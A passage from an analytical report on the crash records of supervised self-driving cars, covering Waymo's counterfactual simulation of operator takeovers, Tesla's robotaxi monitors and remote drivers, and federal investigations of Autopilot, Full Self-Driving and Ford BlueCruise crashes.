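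If Koopman and Osyk are right, the danger should have grown at this stage, as failures became rare enough for operators to relax. If the two crash counts are comparable, Google had three more crashes in its next 0.9 million miles, a lower rate than before. This is weak evidence against their argument, because an attentive operator can do little to prevent the most common crash, in which another driver hits a stationary car from behind.

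### Uber and the San Francisco fleets

Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash in Tempe. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, so the Uber car hit something in at most four. The weak supervision that became apparent with the Tempe crash did not show in this record, which looks as reassuring as Google's when judged by who hit whom.

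The 37 incidents do not give a crash rate without Uber's mileage over the same 18 months. Uber would have needed to drive about four million miles for 37 incidents to match Google's rate of 9.1 crashes per million miles. A fleet with the average American death rate would have about a one in 20 chance of a death over that distance. One death is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Uber's cars were, especially as several companies were testing and any of them could have had the first death. The NTSB's evidence on how Uber supervised its operators is much more informative about the programme than its crash count.

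Cruise's supervised crash rate is available only in combination with other companies'. Chen and Shladover pooled supervised cars from Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and Lyft in San Francisco from December 2019 to November 2022. They found 145 crashes in 9.2 million miles, or 15.7 per million, almost the same as the 15.5 for Uber's ride-hailing drivers in the city. This comparison may understate how well the supervised cars did, because the companies had to report any crash that caused damage, while ride-hailing drivers could leave minor crashes unreported. About 16% of the supervised crashes involved a reported injury, compared with 24% of the Uber drivers' crashes.

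In 26 of the 145 crashes, the operator had switched off the automation just before impact. These operators had noticed something but responded too late or ineffectively. In the other 119, the automation was still on. The test car was stationary in about half of all the crashes, so many of the 119 were probably beyond any operator's control. These figures don't include crashes that operators prevented.

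Pooling also hides differences between the companies. The average of 15.7 could combine one programme with another that crashed twice as often. Teoh and colleagues counted nine police-reportable Cruise crashes outside driverless operation between 2021 and 2024, but they had no supervised mileage for the company from which to calculate a rate.

### Waymo's simulation of what operators prevented

In October 2020, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper lists every contact that Waymo's cars had in part of the Phoenix area, and every contact that Waymo thought they would have had if the operators had not taken over. All five authors worked for Waymo.

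The supervised cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019. Cars with nobody at the wheel drove another 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Both groups drove day and night on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. Schwall and colleagues counted contacts as slight as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

To work out what an operator had prevented, they used counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened without the takeover. It had five steps:

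1. Take the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment the operator took over, along with its sensor recordings.
2. Run the software that was in the car that day, and calculate the path it would have followed over the next few seconds.
3. Compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the simulated car never overlaps with another road user, count no contact.
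4. If there is an overlap, replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how someone would try to avoid a collision, including a delay before they react and limits on how hard they can brake or swerve.
5. Check for an overlap again. If one remains, estimate the severity from what the car hits, the speed and the angle.

The fourth step is needed because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and drives on. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car continues to slow, so the recorded path of the car behind runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked, and the model adds that response.

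The simulation found 27 contacts that the operators had prevented. The cars also had 20 real contacts, 19 of them with an operator and one without. In two of the 19, the operator took over but a contact still occurred, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse one without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated, so their headline figures are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

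Measuring the operators' effect requires counting those two as real contacts when the operator is present. The supervised cars then had 19 contacts, and would have had 46 without their operators.

| | Contacts | Per million miles | Contacts that would set off an airbag | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, as it happened | 19 | 3.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised, simulated without takeovers | 46 | 7.5 | 7 | 1.1 |
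| Driverless | 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

By this estimate, operators prevented 59% of all contacts and five of the seven that would have set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. The driverless rate in the last row is almost meaningless because it comes from a single crash. Cars with a true rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles would have about a 39% chance of at least one contact in 65,000 miles.

### The eight most severe events

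Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag, three of them actual and five simulated. All eight involved a mistake or an offence by another driver.

Two of the three real crashes happened with an operator aboard. In one, a car doing 57 miles an hour in a 35 zone ran into the back of the Waymo. In the other, a driver went through a red light at 36 miles an hour. In the third crash, the Waymo was driverless, and another car hit it from behind as it slowed down.

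In one simulated event, an articulated lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and Waymo's software would have braked from 44 to 31 miles an hour before the impact. In two others, cars pulled out from behind something that blocked the view. In the most severe of the eight, a car turned left across the Waymo's path, and the software would have slowed the Waymo by only 12 miles an hour.

The result of the last simulated event depended heavily on an assumption about the other driver. A car was coming the wrong way at night, and Waymo's software would have stopped in its lane. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was drunk, drowsy or otherwise impaired and would have kept going, so the simulation ended in an impact at 29 miles an hour. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no contact.

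### How well the operators did

Operators were much better at preventing some kinds of contact than others.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and driveways | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
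| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually at a relative speed below 6 miles an hour. An operator waiting at a red light can do little about that. Excluding the 13 of these crashes that happened with an operator aboard leaves 33 supervised contacts. Operators prevented 27, made two less severe, and did not prevent the other four. They failed to avoid six (18%), some of which may have been unavoidable.

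That 18% is the closest equivalent in these records to the miss rate in the formula for unmitigated failures, but the two differ because most of the 33 began with another driver's mistake and the figure covers only situations that ended in a real or simulated contact. It excludes software errors that did no harm because the road happened to be empty.

In the Volvo track tests without automatic braking, 28% of people crashed. If Waymo's operators had done as badly, they would have failed to avoid about nine of the 33 contacts instead of six. The supervised total would have risen from 19 to 22, or from 3.1 to 3.6 per million miles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tests and the road are too different for a direct comparison, but the calculation shows that a crash total dominated by rear-end collisions is a poor measure of supervision.

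### How far to trust the simulation

Waymo had a commercial interest in showing that its software was safe. The obvious bias would be to undercount simulated contacts, since each one is a collision that the software would have failed to avoid. An undercount would also make the operators look less useful than they were. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because it uses Waymo's own model of how other people react. If the simulated drivers brake a little sooner than real ones do, some contacts would be recorded as near misses.

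A small error of this kind could have a large effect. The simulation found no contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since 27 disengagements led to a new simulated contact, there were more than 27,000 in all, or at least one every 226 miles. Most were routine, because Waymo counted every time the automation went off. But if the simulation wrongly cleared one disengagement in 1,000, it missed at least 27 contacts, and the operators prevented at least twice as many as Waymo reported. The possible overcount is smaller, because it cannot exceed the 27 contacts reported.

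Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives a single response to each situation, whereas a real driver might be looking at a phone at the critical moment. They suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses, so that a contact that happens in 30% of simulated runs would count as 0.3 of a contact. This would be more informative than a yes or no, particularly for the thousands of disengagements in which a contact was possible but unlikely.

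The results also cover only the 2019 software in one suburban area. Schwall and colleagues tested the version in the car at the time because later versions had learned from those disengagements and would have had an unfair advantage.

Nobody suffered a severe injury in any real contact, and the simulation predicted none. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without a severe crash gives an upper bound on the severe crash rate of about 49 per 100 million miles. That is about 22 times the human rate of fatal crashes in the IIHS study, so Waymo's supervised record was far too short to show anything about deaths. Schwall and colleagues also say it was too short to draw conclusions about severe crashes in general.

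### The human, the software and the roads

The simulation's rough estimate is that, without operators, the cars in Phoenix would have had about two and a half times as many contacts, and three and a half times as many that set off an airbag. This is good evidence that trained operators made a large difference, even with software that Waymo already trusted to drive alone on the same roads.

Some types of crash didn't happen even in simulation, largely because of the software. In none of the real or simulated contacts did the car leave the road, roll over or hit a fixed object. Such crashes make up 20% of human drivers' collisions on urban roads with similar speed limits, and 27% of the fatal ones. Waymo's cars also never struck a pedestrian or cyclist, though three pedestrians or cyclists ran into a stationary Waymo, in reality or in simulation.

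The effect of easy roads is harder to separate out. Waymo told California that the vast majority of its 2016 test miles there were on ordinary suburban streets in and around Mountain View. The pooled fleets in San Francisco had five times as many crashes per mile as Waymo's supervised cars in Phoenix, even though Waymo counted contacts that did no damage. Dense traffic could explain the difference, but the San Francisco figure also includes other companies' less mature software. In the IIHS data, human drivers had more police-reported crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, partly because Arizona has a lower damage threshold for reporting. Minor crashes were therefore probably easier to avoid in Phoenix, but the city was not necessarily safer overall.

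A better test would be to run the same software with the same operators in both places and simulate every takeover. If the operators prevented many more contacts per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix's roads would explain much of the low rate there.

Schwall and colleagues warn against applying the operators' results to drivers in general, because they expect the operators to avoid collisions better than someone driving normally. Waymo picks people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, educates them about fatigue, restricts their phone use and continually monitors them for drowsiness. Their only task is to supervise. The paper has no comparison group of untrained supervisors, so we cannot tell how much of the 59% depends on the training and monitoring, and how much any sober adult in the seat would have achieved.

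### Does the record justify testing on public roads?

Two months after the Tempe crash, the technology writer Brad Templeton defended testing with safety drivers on public roads in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (Templeton, 2018). He accepts that testing puts the public at risk, and compares this risk with others that people tolerate. Society lets teenagers practise on public roads to improve one driver each, while lessons from one test car can improve a whole fleet. He argues that if the car and its operator together are as safe as an ordinary driver, a test programme is no worse than pizza delivery, which endangers people for a much smaller benefit.

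The benefit has since become easier to see, as Waymo now cites more than 220 million miles without a human driver to support its safety claims, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

Templeton's approximate benchmarks for human drivers range from one small dent per 100,000 miles, or 10 per million, to one death per 80 million miles. Google's rate of 9.1 crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate of 3.1 contacts under supervision are below the benchmark for dents, while the San Francisco fleets' rate of 15.7 is above it. The benchmark for deaths matters most to people who never agreed to take part in the tests, but none of these programmes had driven nearly far enough to be compared with it.

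His argument also depends on how often operators miss something, which he says companies should measure. He expected the car's errors and the operator's to be largely independent, or even to offset each other, since people concentrate harder in difficult traffic. But he feared a "valley of danger", like the dangerous middle period Koopman and Osyk describe, and suggested that Uber might have been in it.

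Uber's case is the strongest support for the objection that a good record in one programme is weak evidence about another. Before March 2018, Google's and Uber's cars had similar kinds of crash, and most of the available data came from Google. Anyone who judged all test programmes by those data would have missed the problems at Uber. Robohub's *Automated vehicle crashes* (2015) had already pointed out that crash counts mean little without details of the crashes, the test conditions and the situations in which operators intervene.

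Michael DeKort, replying under Templeton's post, argued that companies could never drive far enough to meet every dangerous situation, that trying would cause thousands of crashes, and that at least 99.99% of the work should take place in simulation. Waymo's results in Phoenix don't fit the prediction of thousands of crashes, but they support his point about distance. Situations that would have set off an airbag if no operator had been present arose only about once every 870,000 miles, so learning about them on public roads is slow. Another reader suggested parking a fire engine on a private track and having a human drive past it repeatedly while the sensors record, which would test whether the software recognises it without endangering anyone.

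Templeton had already addressed part of this when he wrote that lidar and radar are very hard to simulate accurately, and that nobody would trust a car that had never been proven on real roads. Waymo combines road testing with simulation, which lets it learn from near misses without letting them become crashes. Its operators end a dangerous situation early, and engineers then simulate how it might have continued and add the case to a library for testing later software.

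The record therefore justifies road testing by a programme that can show how well its operators perform. Waymo's figures are reasonable evidence of how well its operators performed in Phoenix in 2019, despite the limits of the simulation. Uber could have made a similar assessment from its takeovers and cabin video, but made little use of them. A regulator could ask every applicant for simulated outcomes of its takeovers and for results from staged faults. It could also have an outside laboratory rerun a sample of the simulations with a different model of how people react.

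## Tesla's robotaxis with hired monitors

Tesla's robotaxi supervisors are employees, like Waymo's operators in Phoenix, but the cars run a modified version of the Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to car owners. The service could show how well hired supervision works with software close to what customers use. Tesla has published much less about its monitors than Waymo did about its operators, so most of the evidence comes from federal crash reports.

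### From the passenger seat to an empty car

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Hired monitors sat in the front passenger seat (Levin, *Tesla Finally Started Robotaxi Rides With No Safety Monitors*, 2026). The monitors were probably Tesla's own precaution. Jacobs wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin* that Texas required them, but Waymo had driven more than half a million miles in Austin without a human driver by the end of 2024.

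It is unclear when monitors moved to the driver's seat, or whether all of them did. SoylentNews' *Tesla's 'Robotaxis' Keep Crashing*, from late 2025, places them in the driver's seat, but Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, still places them in the passenger seat. O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, describes a monitor behind the wheel in July 2025, within weeks of the launch. Tesla states in its crash narratives that a monitor was present, but not where the monitor sat.

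Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which keeps a driver at the wheel, had about 657 cars in August 2026, according to Alvarez's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla had logged 562 test miles in California since 2016, of the 50,000 the state requires before Tesla can test without a driver. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) attributes the delay to Tesla's reluctance to share data with the state's DMV.

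On 22 January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a monitor in the car. Stempel reported that only "a few" cars ran this way at first, alongside monitored ones. Unsupervised rides followed in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026).

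AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes an August crash in which a Cybercab that still had a monitor aboard drove into a water-filled pothole. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that by September Tesla had removed monitors from most of its operations outside the Bay Area. So in late 2026, Tesla's hired supervisors are mainly the Bay Area drivers and the people testing cars elsewhere.

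### Fourteen crashes and an uncertain mileage

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Over an estimated 800,000 miles, that is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 29. The rate is close to the 15.7 for the supervised fleets in San Francisco and far above the 3.1 contacts per million miles for Waymo's supervised cars in Phoenix.

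The interval does not allow for errors in the mileage. Fortune (2026) explains that the cars had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, and that the 800,000 figure is a projection to mid-January. Electrek had earlier put the total to November at about 500,000. In late January, Tesla said only that paid miles had passed 600,000, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). At 600,000 miles, the rate would be 23 per million. Tesla's total may also include rides in the Bay Area, which would make the Austin mileage even smaller.

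A bigger problem has the opposite effect. Paid miles presumably leave out driving without a customer, but the crash count includes it, which would make the crash rate too high. According to Tesla's narratives, which came out later, seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passengers aboard and five with passengers. The other two are unclear. Counting only crashes with passengers gives five to seven in 800,000 paid miles, or 6 to 9 per million. This rate matches crashes to mileage more fairly, but it rests on very few crashes.

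### Four times as many crashes as human drivers?

Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing nearly four times as often as human drivers, according to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). The robotaxis had one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles and a major one every 699,000 miles, according to *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (Jalopnik, 2026).

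The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 14 robotaxi crashes include a pedicab brushing a mirror and a tyre touching a kerb. Such minor contacts seldom appear in the kind of US government data on which Tesla bases its benchmark, and Tesla acknowledges that estimates of unreported crashes may skew it. At one minor collision every 229,000 miles, human drivers would have had 3.5 in 800,000 miles, so the robotaxis would match them if only three or four of the 14 were serious enough to count in the benchmark.

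Quite possibly, three of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough for a person to report to the police. In the IIHS study, about 22% of crashes involving automated vehicles were that serious, and 22% of 14 is about three. Tesla's share could be higher, because companies no longer have to report the slightest contacts when another vehicle hits theirs. The claim that robotaxis crash eight or nine times as often as human drivers is weaker, because its human benchmark includes only police-reported crashes.

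EVXL reports that Tesla's figure for cars using Full Self-Driving with a human present is one crash per 6.36 million miles, over 100 times better than the robotaxis' rate. Hired monitors are surely not 100 times worse than car owners, so most of the gap must come from which crashes are counted and where the cars drive.

Even so, Electrek pointed out in January that matching human drivers would be a modest achievement for a car with a person aboard whose whole job is to prevent crashes. The 14 crashes provide no evidence that the service was safer than human driving, though they don't establish that it was four times as dangerous.

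### What caused the crashes

Until May 2026 Tesla redacted the written account of every robotaxi crash as confidential. It then released the accounts of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* (Electrek, 2026) gives them in full. All 17 happened in Austin with a monitor aboard. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) labels eight as caused by third parties, seven as contacts by the automated car and two as remote driving. The table divides the seven further.

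| Cause | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla (mph) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0–6 | Rear-end collisions at lights; a bus turning; a car reversing the wrong way |
| Software steered or reversed into something | 5 | 1–18 | Metal chain, trailer hitch, parked tow truck, electrical pole, kerb |
| Dog in the road, or a tyre punctured by uneven pavement | 2 | 17–27 | The car slowed both times |
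| Remote driver hit something | 2 | 8–9 | Metal fence, construction barricade |

Electrek concluded that most of the 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault. That is right if the software is not blamed for the crashes involving the dog, the puncture and the remote drivers, which leaves five. But the remote drivers are part of Tesla's service, so their crashes count when judging how safe the service is. It would also be unfair to remove blameless crashes from the robotaxis' record alone before comparing it with that of human drivers, because the human benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault.

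The five software errors are the best evidence of how the monitors performed. One car turned into a car park at 6 miles an hour and hit a chain across the entrance. An emergency stop from that speed takes about half a metre, so a monitor who saw the chain could have braked very late and still avoided it. The others have possible explanations besides inattention. The pole was behind the car, and the tow truck touched the left-hand mirror, on the far side from anyone in the passenger seat. These monitors may have been looking in the right direction but unable to judge the gap.

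### Crashes under remote driving

In July 2025 a car in Austin stopped at the side of a street and would not move. The monitor asked for help, and a remote driver took control, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. Somebody suffered a minor injury, presumably the monitor, since there were no passengers. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. O'Kane reported that Tesla had told lawmakers it allows remote driving only below 10 miles an hour.

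Both cars had a monitor aboard, and a stop from 9 miles an hour takes just over a metre. A monitor who has just handed a problem to a remote driver may assume that the driver can see the way ahead, while the driver may rely on the monitor to speak up. It is unclear which of them was supposed to be watching.

A third case followed in Houston in May 2026, when a remote driver trying to get a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five cases by November. In two of the five, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the form's narrative, not in its driver field.

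Remote interventions that go well don't produce crash reports, so every intervention in the reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observed. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive cars remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate the collision rate for remote driving.

### Fewer crashes, or fewer miles?

Tesla's defenders cite the low speeds and a better record in mid-2026. The federal reports for mid-June to mid-July list two crashes, and in both another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Alvarez described this as a month in which the fleet caused no crashes.

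Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' are not crashing because they are not running* had already attributed an earlier clean report to how few cars were on the road. In June, trackers had seen only 31 active cars across all of Tesla's markets in a week, 14 of them running without a monitor or driver. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Eight of the first 14 crashes involved a Tesla hitting something, a rate of about 10 such crashes per million miles. If the fleet drove 100,000 miles in the good month, one such crash would be expected, and the chance of having none would be more than one in three.

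The fleet then grew quickly, and the total number of crashes rose from 22 in July to 43 in the data available in November. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. Crashes without monitors rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August, then fell to six in September.

The published driverless mileage suggests that crashes grew more slowly than mileage, although Motorhead argues the opposite. Tesla disclosed 380,000 driverless miles in late July, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September. The rate fell from between 16 and 24 crashes per million miles to between 9 and 11, depending on whether the July figure ran to the end of June or the end of July.

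Tesla's own safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over that distance, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out one in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and somebody went to hospital.

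The absence of airbag deployments is more informative. If human drivers would average 4.1 deployments, they would have none only about one time in 60. But Tesla kept these cars off highways, and in the 43 reports the median speed before a crash was 1 mile an hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Human drivers restricted to the same streets might average fewer than 4.1 deployments.

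These totals leave out crashes involving some of Tesla's hired supervisors. In September, Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers had four crashes, one at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia and two with minor injuries. Tesla reported them in the Level 2 database, alongside its customers' crashes, and redacted the narratives. None of the 17 earlier narratives describes a crash in the Bay Area, although Tesla had hundreds of cars there by August. Tesla may also report any crashes there as Level 2, since the cars have a driver.

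### How much the monitors helped

Monitors did intervene. Fortune reported that a rider in July 2025 described one stepping in at a railway crossing. But monitors also let some mistakes happen. Within weeks of the launch, NHTSA was asking Tesla about videos of cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. Tesla has not published the number of interventions, so the 14 crashes don't show whether monitors prevented five others or 500.

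Comparing the service before and after the monitors left does not show whether they made the cars safer. Driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million, compared with 17.5 for the monitored cars. These rates are not directly comparable, because the monitored rate uses paid miles, while Tesla's driverless total appears to include empty ones. If the monitored cars drove as far empty as they did with customers, their rate would be about 9 per million, below the driverless rate. The 95% interval for the driverless rate, roughly 8 to 18 per million, includes both 9 and 17.5.

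The software, the cities and the cars also changed over the same months, and Tesla presumably removed monitors first where it expected the least trouble. Eight months after the monitored car hit a chain in Austin, another Tesla, apparently with no monitor aboard, hit a chain while turning into a car park in Dallas at 5 miles an hour. These two crashes don't show how many similar collisions monitors prevented.

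Tesla could answer much of this by simulating what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did for Phoenix. It would be best to start with the Bay Area drivers, because there are hundreds of them and they can steer the car as well as stop it.

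## The safety record of partial automation in private cars

Tesla owners supervise software closely related to that in the robotaxis, but no employer trains them or checks on them. Federal investigators have examined hundreds of their crashes, as well as two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Investigators start from crashes, so their files leave out the hazards that owners handled well. The files are useful for studying how owners fail, but estimating how often they fail also requires mileage data, which few carmakers publish.

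### The Autopilot inquiry

NHTSA opened its inquiry in 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot were hitting emergency vehicles parked on the road. When it widened the inquiry in June 2022, it described 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The collision warning sounded in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic braking came on in about half. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

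NHTSA's final analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The agency excluded 377 of them.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
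| Driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes (54%) and less than two seconds in eight. A car at 70 miles an hour covers 156 metres in five seconds and needs about 70 metres for an emergency stop, so a driver with five seconds' view has roughly 2.7 seconds to notice the hazard and start braking. In the 135 crashes with a record of the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

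Sudden hazards therefore can't explain most of these crashes. The file excludes owners who saw the hazard and braked, so the 54% doesn't measure how often owners miss visible hazards. People steering by hand also hit plainly visible things, but NHTSA gave no equivalent figure for manual driving, so it is hard to say how much of the inattention came from Autopilot.

The 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs are easier to attribute to the design. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and if the driver pushed hard enough, it stopped steering but left cruise control on. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering cut out. The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering automatically. These crashes are examples of interventions that cause harm, the second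 term in the formula for supervised crashes.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it monitored drivers weakly and let them use the system very freely. The agency closed its inquiry in April 2024, after Tesla's recall. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that Tesla replaced the hand-written rules in Full Self-Driving with a single neural network in version 12, released in 2024. All 956 crashes in the inquiry happened before version 12, so they are weak evidence of how often today's software fails, but better evidence about the drivers, who have changed less.

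### The inquiries into Full Self-Driving

The first of NHTSA's two main investigations of the newer system concerns its performance in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relies on cameras, with software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software gave no warning about poor visibility until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, investigators found further crashes in which the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

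Tesla started work on a fix in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the fix might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends.

Nine crashes are known among millions of cars, but nobody knows the full number. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either redacted or requests for redaction.

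The second investigation, from October 2025, concerns cars that break traffic laws. NHTSA has focused on intersections but is also examining railway crossings and driving next to oncoming traffic. According to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026), the investigation began with 58 incidents, including more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. These errors may be harder for a driver to catch than a missed obstacle. A driver can see a stationary truck from far away, but gets no warning before a car that has stopped properly at a red light wrongly sets off.

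After a crash, it is often unclear at first whether the automation was on. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. Condon reported that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A driver facing prosecution has a reason to blame the software. In October, a man in California drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a patrol car. He also said that Full Self-Driving was on, but this has not been confirmed.

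In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November that federal filings listed three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged. The records were redacted, so readers cannot tell whether each crash involved a missed hazard or was one that no driver could have avoided. Tesla could often answer such questions from its logs, but it seldom does so publicly.

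### Two fatal BlueCruise crashes

The most detailed evidence about what an owner was doing before a crash comes from a fatal collision on a Texas interstate on 24 February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise was travelling at about 75 miles an hour when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's cabin camera recorded where its driver looked over the last five seconds, and NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the sequence.

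| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

At that speed an emergency stop takes about 80 metres, so he had to start braking about 2.4 seconds before impact. In the 2.6 seconds before that point, he was looking for directions to a charging station and glanced at the road once, for 0.4 seconds.

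Ford's system classified the driver as attentive. It gave an alert after five or eight seconds of continuous looking away, depending on where the driver was looking, and even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. None of his last glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the limit in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices. The system had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he looked back at the screen after each alert. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

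Eight days later, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on an interstate in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m., killing their drivers. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. Its 23-year-old driver had been drinking, had cannabis in her blood and was probably using a phone. Investigators tested an identical system and found that it could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it.

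Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash. Ford told the board that it does not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. Partial automation is most useful on long highway journeys, so owners may rely on it most where automatic braking is least able to protect them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected to features that worked as Ford intended, such as the timer, hands-free driving in roadworks, and a cruise control that drivers could set to 20 miles an hour above the limit. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, which is true but doesn't answer the board's criticism.

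The crashes also show why federal crash reports can't be used to rank carmakers. Ford learned of the Texas crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 reports of crashes with partial automation, while Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the national total. Tesla has many customers who use these systems heavily, but its cars also report many crashes automatically, and the NTSB thinks the gap is too large to be explained by a difference in the number of crashes alone.

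### Does partial automation add anything to automatic braking?

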